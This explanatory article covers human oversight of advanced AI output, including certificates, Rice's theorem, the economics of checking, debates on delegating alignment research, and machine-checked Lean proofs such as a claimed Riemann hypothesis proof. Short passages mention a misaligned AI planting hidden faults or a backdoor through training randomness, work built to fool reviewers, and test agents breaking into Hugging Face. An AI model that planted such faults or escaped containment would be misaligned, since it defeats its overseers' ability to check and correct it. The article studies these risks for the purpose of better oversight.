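# Human oversight of AGI outputs: checking the work, asking for reasons, and keeping the power to correct or shut down

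## What does overseeing an AI system's work involve?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to check what an AI system does, learn why, and correct or stop it. Company boards and factory inspectors were overseeing other people's work before AI existed. Oversight has become harder as AI systems have begun to produce proofs, programs, designs and scientific claims that few people, and sometimes none, can fully follow.

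Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, is the hardest case for oversight. Definitions vary, and *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a study of how engineers justify confidence in risky systems, describes AGI as potentially superhuman at significant activities, with imagination, independent goals and possibly consciousness. Researchers also disagree about whether any current system qualifies. The answer matters little for oversight, which becomes difficult whenever a system produces more than its reviewers can reliably check, or work too advanced for them to judge. That can happen in one field while the system remains poor in others. It matters more whether the system is an agent, meaning one that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages,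 as well as producing text. An agent's mistake may take effect before anyone reviews it, as when it sends a message that should not have gone out.

Concerns about switching off intelligent machines date from the first years of computing. Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk, imagined machines that think more intelligently than people do. He said that even if people could keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. In another BBC talk from about the same time, he expected machines to take control at some stage. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes both passages and reads them as satire with a serious purpose, so they are weak evidence of Turing's views on the off switch as an engineering measure. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, made an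 engineering argument. Machines act far faster than people over a limited range of tasks, and people may understand what a machine did only long after it has finished. They may then act too late, like a driver who reacts too slowly to avoid a wall. Wiener also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with sound muscles who cannot stand because his body sends no signals about its position. The operator has a working switch but may not know "until too late, when to turn it off".

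### Why reading the output no longer suffices

The simplest way to check a proof or a program is to read it, but some are too long for anyone to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and it ran to roughly 17 million lines of code, more than any human can digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. At ten seconds a line, a reader working 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years.

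Reviewers of ordinary software face a milder form of the same strain, and many say they don't fully understand the AI-written code they read. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 specialists in the United States and Europe for its 2026 report on code review. According to Inc. Russia's account of the results, 82% said that staff still reviewed most or all AI-written code by hand, and half said that the number of proposed changes per developer had risen by at least a quarter since their companies adopted AI tools. Only 26% were confident that they understood AI-written code as well as code written by a person, while 58% said they grasped its general intent but not all the details. Respondents were judging their own understanding, so these last two figures measure confidence rather than skill.

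Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that even the people actively developing a complex program often do not understand what a given change will do, so reading the code more carefully would not be enough. They conclude that watching an AI system's code changes in real time is not meaningful oversight, although developers can still test the code or, in some cases, prove things about it.

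### Checking, asking for reasons, and stopping

Oversight requires several different powers, which an invented example can illustrate. A maker of electric buses asks an AI agent to design a new battery cell. The engineers specify 20% more energy per kilogram than the current cell, at least 80% of the original capacity after 1,500 full charges, and no fire when a nail pierces the casing. A day later the agent returns a recipe for the electrolyte (the substance that carries charge between the electrodes), a layout for the electrodes, and a page of explanation. The recipe contains an additive that nobody at the company has used. The agent has also ordered solvent from a supplier and changed the charging settings on the company's test rig.

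The engineers can check the cell without knowing how the agent arrived at it, by building fifty and repeatedly charging and discharging them. If a full cycle takes four hours, 1,500 cycles take 250 days, even if the agent produced the design in a day. Rare failures are even harder to test for. If 3,000 cells go through a simulated year of driving without a fire, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one cell in a thousand would burn in such a year. A bus with 5,000 cells could still average up to about five fires a year. Bloomfield and Rushby write that critical computer-controlled systems are usually required to fail less than once in a billion demands, and that testing cannot establish such a figure without a near-complete understanding of how the system works.

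When the engineers ask for reasons, they may want to understand how the battery cell works or why the agent chose its recipe. If the additive works by forming a protective film on an electrode, they know to worry about whatever breaks the film, such as charging in the cold, and can test for it. But an explanation can get the chemistry right and still leave out how the agent arrived at the recipe. Perhaps the agent searched with a simulator that models cold charging badly, and the recipe scored well because of that flaw. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a thorough understanding of AI systems based on machine learning infeasible at present, because developers arrive at the systems' inner workings by experiment on training examples. Chemists may still be able to understand the cell, because they can take it apart.

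A successful check does not show why the work is correct. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, wrote that the Riemann proof was "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human yet understood it.

Oversight also includes the power to correct the agent's work or stop the agent. The engineers can reject the recipe, cancel the solvent, restore the rig's settings, halt the agent and, once the buses are on the road, recall the cells. Halting the agent takes planning, because if it stops while it has a rack of cells on charge, something else has to switch off the charger. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a train that fails safely by coming to a halt, after which staff take it out of service. An agent halfway through a task may have no similarly safe state to stop in. A company that can halt the agent also may not know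 when it should, and if it had a switch but no tests, it would be in the position of Wiener's patient.

### Meeting the specification and wanting the right thing

Suppose the cell passes every test. The engineers have then completed verification, which is checking that an output meets its specification, the precise statement of its requirements. The buses go to a city with hard winters, where drivers charge them at −15 °C, and within a year the cells have lost half their capacity. The engineers had run every test at 25 °C because the specification did not mention cold weather, and more tests at that temperature would not have revealed the problem. The fault lay in validation, which is checking that the specification captures what people actually want.

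Bloomfield and Rushby's definition of failure covers both problems. A system fails when it departs from its "explicitly specified or implicitly expected behavior", and the cold buses broke an implicit expectation. Implicit expectations are hard to check because nobody has listed them. A more capable designer may make things worse, because it can search more widely for ways to meet the written requirements and find more designs that sacrifice something unwritten. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

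Computers can do much of the verification once a specification exists. Validation is harder to delegate to them because it concerns what people want. An AI system can still help, for instance by listing operating conditions the engineers forgot. The engineers can also ask which temperatures the agent assumed, but somebody at the bus company has to recognise that winter matters.

### A conclusion, a design and an action

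The agent's reply contains several things that need different checks. Its statement that the additive forms a protective film is a conclusion, which has no effect until somebody relies on it, so chemists can take as long as they like to check it. Before other people start to base decisions on the claim, the chemists need evidence that does not depend on the agent's word. They can open a used cell and look for the film, or ask another laboratory to repeat the work.

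The recipe and the electrode layout are a design, and a design can fail even if every conclusion behind it is true, because its parts affect one another and their surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unanticipated interactions among components that each work as required. They say such interactions played a part in the Chernobyl accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers therefore have to test the cell in its pack and the pack in the bus, under the conditions of use. They can do this before any passenger depends on the result, while correcting a fault after the buses have gone on sale means recalling them.

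The solvent order and the new charging settings are actions already taken, so people can no longer decide whether to accept them, only notice them and, where possible, undo them. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which catch some fraud after the event and reverse the transaction. The bus company can likewise cancel an order until the lorry leaves, but if the new settings have set a cell on fire, restoring the old ones won't undo the damage. For actions that nobody can reverse, a useful check has to come earlier and cover what the agent is allowed to do. A program is a design while it sits in a file, but it becomes a series of actions when an agent runs it. This is why containment, rather than code review, was the relevant safeguard when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

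When no better measure is available, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose reviewers look at half of the agent's orders, spot 80% of the bad ones among them, and can still cancel half of those. They undo 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or a fifth, of all the bad orders. Perfect detection would raise the figure only to a quarter. The measure is crude because it counts a wasted drum of solvent the same as a fire, but it shows where extra effort would help.

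### Before, during and after use

Manheim and Homewood draw on earlier work on autonomous weapons that divides human control into three stages: design decisions before use, operational decisions during use, and review afterwards.

The bus company can test the cell before use. It can also limit the agent with a spending cap, a list of approved suppliers, or a simple circuit that cuts off the charger above a fixed voltage. Bloomfield and Rushby favour such guards because engineers can understand and test the circuit even if they cannot understand the agent. They acknowledge that this approach is limited because some guards, such as those in a self-driving car, must perceive their surroundings, which itself tends to depend on AI.

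While an AI system is in use, a person can watch it and step in. This helps only if the person can notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. If an overheating battery cell catches fire in ninety seconds and the engineer on duty needs two minutes to read the alarm and reach the switch, the engineer can't prevent the fire. Manheim and Homewood's own example is fuel injection in a car, which runs too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers control it with built-in limits.

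After a system has been used, reviewers go through the logs, repair what they can and settle who is liable. Manheim and Homewood see some value in this even when the damage is permanent, because managers who expect to answer for failures have a reason to prevent them, and other firms receive a warning. All of this depends on the reviewers being able to tell that something went wrong. A second reviewer may catch what a tired colleague missed, but adding reviewers does not help if none of them understands the system well enough to recognise that type of failure.

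Writers disagree on what to call these activities. Manheim and Homewood found that academic and policy texts often conflate "oversight" and "control". They draw on Cullen and Brennan's 2017 study of company boards, which found the same confusion in management. That study defined control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as monitoring other people's activities without acting directly. Manheim and Homewood adapt the distinction for AI. For them, control is operational and takes place before or during use, while oversight either follows use or belongs to management and policy. A circuit that cuts off a battery charger is control, and an inquiry into a burnt battery cell is oversight. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, is also oversight, because it prevents nothing until someone acts on the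 findings. They call control and oversight together "supervision", which is close to the broad sense of oversight that includes the power to stop a system.

The distinction is also useful within that broad sense. A company can have logs, audits and quarterly reports on its agents without being able to prevent anything they do. It can also have a means of prevention that is mostly nominal. People often say a system has a "human in the loop" when someone must approve its decisions, but Manheim and Homewood warn that some designs include the person only as a formality. If the agent sends the purchasing manager 400 orders a day, spending a minute on each takes nearly seven hours, and nothing on an order form for solvent would help the manager tell a bad recipe from a good one. Manheim and Homewood therefore want the developer or the company that deploys a system to argue, for each risk, why its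 method of supervision is sufficient, and they do not accept the presence of a human in the loop as an answer.

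## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order, starting at 2, takes 24 divisions. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. Anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second, but recovering the pair from its product is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this. If checking AI output were always this much easier than producing it, people could oversee systems far more capable than themselves.

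### Certificates and the class NP

A certificate is extra information, supplied with an answer, that makes the answer quick to check. If an AI system claims that 8,633 is not prime, the number 89 is a certificate, because one division is enough to confirm that 89 is a factor.

Some claims that no better answer exists also have certificates. Suppose a workshop earns $30 on each table and $20 on each chair. A table takes two hours to make and a chair takes one. Each uses one sheet of plywood, and the workshop has 100 hours and 80 sheets. An AI system recommends 20 tables and 60 chairs, which would earn $1,800. The owner can easily confirm that the plan fits the limits, but comparing it with every other plan would take much longer. The certificate is an instruction to add the two limits together. With T tables and C chairs, 2T + C ≤ 100 and T + C ≤ 80, so 3T + 2C ≤ 180. Multiplying both sides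 by $10 shows that no plan can earn more than $1,800. Cook's *Automation and Validation* mentions certificates for optimisation problems like this one, for solving equations and for finding primes.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe, without a proof, that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find. But NP includes only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so this belief gives no reason to expect that a business plan or a theory of ageing will come with a certificate.

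A good checker can also help find the answer. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* shows that a language model can solve some otherwise intractable problems with the help of a checker that can determine, from the opening of an answer, whether any continuation would meet the requirements.

### Problems without a cheap check

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI and the University of Manchester, describes problems that have a "generator–verifier gap". Their solutions are concrete objects, such as graphs or polynomials, that are hard to find but easy for a computer to check. Two earlier collections of unsolved problems for testing AI systems, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, contain only problems of this kind.

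Most open problems in mathematics have no such gap, because they require a proof of a general statement. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, for instance, is that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with 1 on top. For n = 5, anyone can check that 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. But a billion such sums would leave infinitely many values of n uncovered.

Even when checking an answer is easier than finding it, the checking program can be faulty. In July 2026, FrontierMath: Open Problems removed two problems because their checkers might have rejected correct solutions. HorizonMath accepts some formulas if they match a reference number to many digits, which is strong evidence but not a proof. A checker also can't show that a problem has no solution; it can only keep rejecting attempts. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10–40% of its problems are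 unsolvable.

Adamczewski and Bloom avoid these restrictions by asking for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved conjectures, with a budget of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other models settled none. The two successes cost $218 and $247, but the expected cost per solution, including failed attempts, is about $10,000. Formal proof makes general statements easy to check too, but it gives the prover more work, so a model may find a correct argument and still run out of money while translating it into Lean.

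Long-term plans are hard to check because the relevant facts lie in the future. Suppose a city asks an AI system for a thirty-year plan to prevent flooding. Engineers can check the sums and the capacity of the pumps, but they can't yet check how fast the sea will rise or whether the council of 2045 will pay for maintenance. Waiting may not show whether the plan was good either. If the city stays dry for thirty years, the plan may have worked, or there may have been no severe storm.

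A single hidden fault in a large program is hard to find because the reviewer doesn't know where to look. Suppose that one of 1,000 modules is faulty and a reviewer reads 50, chosen at random. The reviewer has a 5% chance of reading the faulty module, and would have to read 950 modules to raise that chance to 95%. The same sample is much better at detecting widespread carelessness. If 60 modules are faulty, the chance of missing all of them is only about 4%. Sampling is therefore more useful for judging a program's general quality than for detecting a single dangerous fault. Faults that arise from the interaction of two modules are even harder to find, since a sample of 50 includes both modules only about once in 400 times.

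These figures apply if the reviewer recognises every fault in the modules they read and nobody can predict which modules those will be. If the reviewer always reads the login and payment code, an attacker can put the fault somewhere else. Running the program may not reveal the fault either. Course slides from the University of Waterloo include a program with a branch that runs only when a hash, a scrambled number computed from the input, equals 10. If the hash has four billion equally likely values, a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching that branch.

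### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem limits what a reviewer can expect from a program that inspects any code and reports whether it is safe. The theorem applies to properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

The theorem follows from Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program always returns the number 7. To learn whether some program Q stops, we could write a new program that runs Q and then returns 7. The new program always returns 7 if Q stops, and never does if Q runs forever. The algorithm could therefore tell us whether Q stops, which Turing proved impossible in general. In *Program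 Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of the theorem for tools that discover facts about programs and for tools that check claims about them.

Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct. No method can decide for every program whether it will stop, but it is easy to write programs that clearly do, such as one that adds two numbers and returns the result, or one in which every loop runs a fixed number of times. A checking tool can also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes returning "don't know". The reviewer can then reject any program that gets this result and ask for a simpler one, or for one with a proof attached. This rejects some correct programs, but it moves work from the reviewer to the producer, who can choose a form that is easy to check.

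A formal proof of correctness covers only what its authors have specified. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked into collision-avoidance software that had such a proof. The guarantee held only under conditions such as two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and the same altitude. Cook points out that collision-avoidance software would be unnecessary if everything flew that way.

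### Could people delegate alignment research to AI?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people need not solve the whole problem themselves if they can build an AI system that does useful alignment research and if they can judge its work. This plan depends on good research being easier to recognise than to produce.

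One of Leike's examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12 hours in all, and reviewing committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement doesn't show that the committees were right, and Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that the conference accepts. He also points out that if nobody could recognise good alignment research, human researchers would have the same problem, since a person who found a solution could not persuade others to use it. But a misaligned AI system might plant faults in its work, which human researchers seldom do.

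Alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks checking is much easier than producing in nearly every field of research and development. John Wentworth disputes this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that if he investigated almost any object in his house, he would find a flaw he had not noticed but would have paid to fix. Buyers overlook these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Wentworth thinks delegated alignment research would go wrong in the same way, because the people delegating it do not know what to look for.

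A certificate would not solve this problem. If an AI system gave Wentworth a proof that a certain fridge was the best for him by his long-term values, he could not tell whether its assumptions about those values were correct. People may also learn little from a failure. In another of his examples, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. When the product fails, the worker who made one connector still doesn't know whether he did his job correctly.

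One reader replied to Wentworth that a buyer does not need the best possible fridge, and that people gain enormously by relying on work they could not do themselves. This is a good answer for fridges, whose faults are mostly tolerable, but a weaker one for alignment research, where one overlooked flaw could outweigh everything the research got right.

Defenders of delegation also argue that a flaw can be easier to confirm than to find. A security hole may take weeks to find, but someone who claims to have found one can prove it by breaking in. People could therefore ask AI systems to look for flaws in one another's work, and check only the reported flaws. Sceptics answer that people would rarely know about flaws too subtle for them to confirm, so the lack of known examples proves little. Researchers could test part of this by measuring how long experts take to confirm known flaws.

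A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier statement of Leike's plan, objected that selecting research that looks promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the others. They approve 9 sound proposals and about 50 unsound ones, so roughly 85% of those approved are unsound. This calculation assumes that no system has yet learned to exploit the reviewers' mistakes.

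Leike accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. He describes a malicious AI system that plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, by controlling only the randomness in a model's training. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. He also accepts that when code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Wentworth sees a significant probability that most alignment work can be delegated successfully, although he does not expect delegation to work as a rule.

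The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. If an AI system proposes a defence against a known attack, people can test the defence by trying the attack. If it argues that a future system will remain honest after becoming more capable than its designers, their position is closer to that of the city with the thirty-year flood plan.

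### The economics of checking

Even when people can check AI output, they may not be able to afford to check all of it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which this cost limits growth. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of checking it is

c = w × t / S

where w is the wage of an expert checker, t is the time before the truth about the result emerges, and S is the checker's experience. The time t ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Firms automate a task when AI is cheaper than human labour, and people can affordably check the result only if c is below a budget, B. AI work adds to productive capacity only when a task meets both conditions.

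Suppose people can afford to check half of all tasks, spread evenly across those that are easy and hard to automate. When AI can do 40% of tasks, checked AI work covers 20% of all tasks. When AI can do every task, checked work covers 50%, and more computing power cannot raise that share. Unchecked work that departs from what people wanted still uses up resources. Experience may also decline, because junior staff learn to check work by doing the routine tasks that AI takes over. In the simplest version of the model, halving the time people spend on practice eventually halves S, which doubles the cost of checking if wages stay the same.

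The checking budget depends partly on who pays for failures. If passengers bore the whole cost of a battery fire, the bus company would have less reason to pay for tests. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would give firms a reason to raise their checking budgets.

Some of the model's assumptions are open to doubt. Catalini and colleagues count unchecked work as unproductive even when it is correct. But an accurate translation is useful whether or not anyone checks it, so the limit on growth is probably less strict than in the model. They also assume, without measuring it, a large penalty when one AI system checks another, reasoning that the two share blind spots. If a first checker misses 10% of faults, a second with unrelated weaknesses reduces the misses to 1%, while one with identical weaknesses leaves them at 10%. Real systems could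 fall anywhere between these figures.

The propositions in the core model give the direction of each effect but not its size. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI is removing the work on which juniors train, and cite a 2025 finding that employment of workers aged 22–25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to others. This fits their account, but it doesn't show that reviewers have become less skilled or checking more expensive.

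The cost of checking can also change. According to *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how firms buy and combine AI services, high checking costs discourage firms from assembling work from separate AI components. But if checking is difficult only because nobody has invested in the tools, this effect should weaken as the tools improve. Catalini and colleagues' formula allows for such improvement, because better monitoring shortens t. They also recognise an "easy verification" category, which includes mathematical proofs, where people can check a result without knowing how the system found it. An automatic test can reveal a software fault in minutes rather than weeks, but the city would still have to wait decades to learn whether its flood plan had worked.

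## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. After four years of work, twelve referees were only 99% sure it was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check every step, a project that ran from 2003 to 2014, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Mathematicians now do the same with proofs that AI systems write, mostly in the language Lean. In November 2026 one program checked a proof of 17 million lines in just over three minutes.

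A successful check shows that one precisely stated theorem follows from a short list of axioms, but not whether an accompanying paper in English is correct or why the theorem is true.

### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. For the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even, the statement is that for all whole numbers a and b, if a = 2k for some k and b = 2m for some m, then a + b = 2n for some n. The proof supplies n = k + m and cites the rule of algebra by which 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). Lean would report an error if the proof asserted this equality without justifying it.

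Lean checks a proof in two steps. A large program called the elaborator translates what a person or an AI system has written, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the translated proof one step at a time. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, that people need to trust only the kernel. If the AI system or the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result. The full proof is therefore a certificate whose value does not depend on who or what produced it.

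Every proof starts from axioms, and Lean has three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if they imply each other. The second lets one choose a member from any nonempty collection. The third makes objects equal when they are grouped as equivalent, as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4 are. Authors can add their own axioms, including the theorem they are supposed to prove, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also reveals unfinished work. If an author writes "sorry" in place of a missing proof, Lean compiles the file with a warning and records the gap as an extra axiom.

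People writing proofs in Lean can usually build on theorems from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. By June 2026 Mathlib held more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). Formalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a language such as Lean, used to be very slow. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that one textbook page could take days or weeks, even when Lean already had all the necessary concepts.

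AI systems have changed this within a year. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a swarm of its agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November it had cut the time to 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*. The quality has varied. Meta claimed in May to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but its work was full of errors.

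The kernel is also software, and it has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published what he took to be an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kumar had a Lean proof that some number never reaches 1, but he had no example of one. He then found that his method could make Lean accept "False", a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. According to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), the kernel had skipped a check on certain data types. Lean's developers released a corrected version on the day they received the bug report.

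An AI system that searches until the kernel accepts something could run into such a bug without anyone intending it. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages because, as Hindustan Times explains, a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 Lean files, with a four-page note in place of a research paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed their statement. The communities applied four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out on 12 November for any proof of this kind. The theorem must be the right one, the files must compile, the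 code must prove that theorem, and the proof must be valid without exploiting a flaw in Lean. Much of the detail comes from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a public log that Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept as he ran the checks.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes a complex number s, a point on a plane, and returns another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann proposed that all its other zeros lie on a single line. Mathlib's version is that for every complex number s,

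if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at s = 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so the definition excludes that point. Mathlib had this definition long before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording of the theorem they had to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that formalised the zeta function and the hypothesis. Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). This is a useful test because a subtly wrong definition would probably fail to give those statements.

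Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error. A Lean project records which versions of Lean and its libraries the code uses so that other people can compile it independently, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains. Dozens of people did so and produced the same exported proof. Enter.co reported that one rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, matched every one of the original's more than 61 billion bytes.

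A library of this size could contain a trick, such as attaching the name of the Riemann hypothesis to an easier statement. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis. Two independent programs compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found them identical. Sutherland ran a similar comparison on five theorems, with the placeholder "sorry" in place of each proof in the reference file. One of the five theorems extends the result to Dirichlet L-functions, a family related to the zeta function, but the communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis.

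None of the five theorems depends on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains no "sorry" and no hidden assumption. Sutherland's log had these results for the proof itself at 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Passed all 175,187 files |
| nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust | Accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes |
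| con-leche, another separate kernel | Accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean, file by file | Passed all files, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| Lean's kernel on the whole exported proof | Still running |
| Older versions of con-leche and con-ron | No verdict, because they could not handle one data type in the proof |

The programs con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided set theory is sound. This answers the worry that the Collatz episode raised about Lean's kernel. The communities also ran their checkers on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with the check.

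Accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof by 21 November. The communities' statement of that date lists it among the programs that had, but Enter.co reported that two runs of that kernel were still going in Sutherland's log on 22 November. Somebody else may have completed a run before the statement. The discrepancy matters little, since the same kernel had already accepted every file separately and other checkers had accepted the whole proof.

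Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so AI from one company helped both to write the proof and to check it. He published the files and the commands, so other people don't have to take his word for the results, which would have been a serious weakness. The fastest check takes under four minutes on a computer with 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland has put the probability that something is wrong at about zero.

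The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years' wait after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians, so they allow no award before late 2028. By early December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

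### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

Alpöge published no conventional paper, so nobody could confuse the Lean proof with a written one. OpenAI released both a paper and Lean code in September 2026, when it claimed to have proved that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". This means that the solution starts smooth and breaks down after a finite time. OpenAI described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the code and the paper differ, and argue that the code therefore gives no assurance that the paper's argument is correct.

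The differences can arise from how AI systems formalise a proof. A system starts with a theorem already stated in Lean and a proof in English. It writes a Lean proof, submits it for checking, and revises it until Lean accepts it. The English proof is only a guide, and the procedure doesn't test whether the Lean proof follows it. If the English proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

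Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative. But at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 while this factorisation gives −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor is negative for x ≥ −1. Anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken, even though the theorem is true.

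A similar mismatch appears in the Navier–Stokes work. One step in OpenAI's paper concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N measures the rate of change in a fixed direction and F is a known smooth function of two variables. The paper needs to show that the solution φ cannot be much larger or rougher than F. If ‖F‖ᵣ stands for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, the two versions are:

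- In the paper, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- In Lean, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here C and K are constants that do not depend on F. To bound φ itself (m = 0), the paper uses four derivatives of F and the Lean code uses five. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of up to about 1 + |k|, and controlling one extra derivative of F cancels one such factor. With four extra derivatives, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is just fast enough for their sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a sum with the fourth power instead of the third, so it needs one more derivative.

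The five-derivative version is weaker because it assumes more about F. It may be enough for the final theorem, but a mathematician who wanted to use the paper's four-derivative estimate elsewhere would have no machine-checked proof of it. Bastounis and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in an estimate involving pressure, where the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

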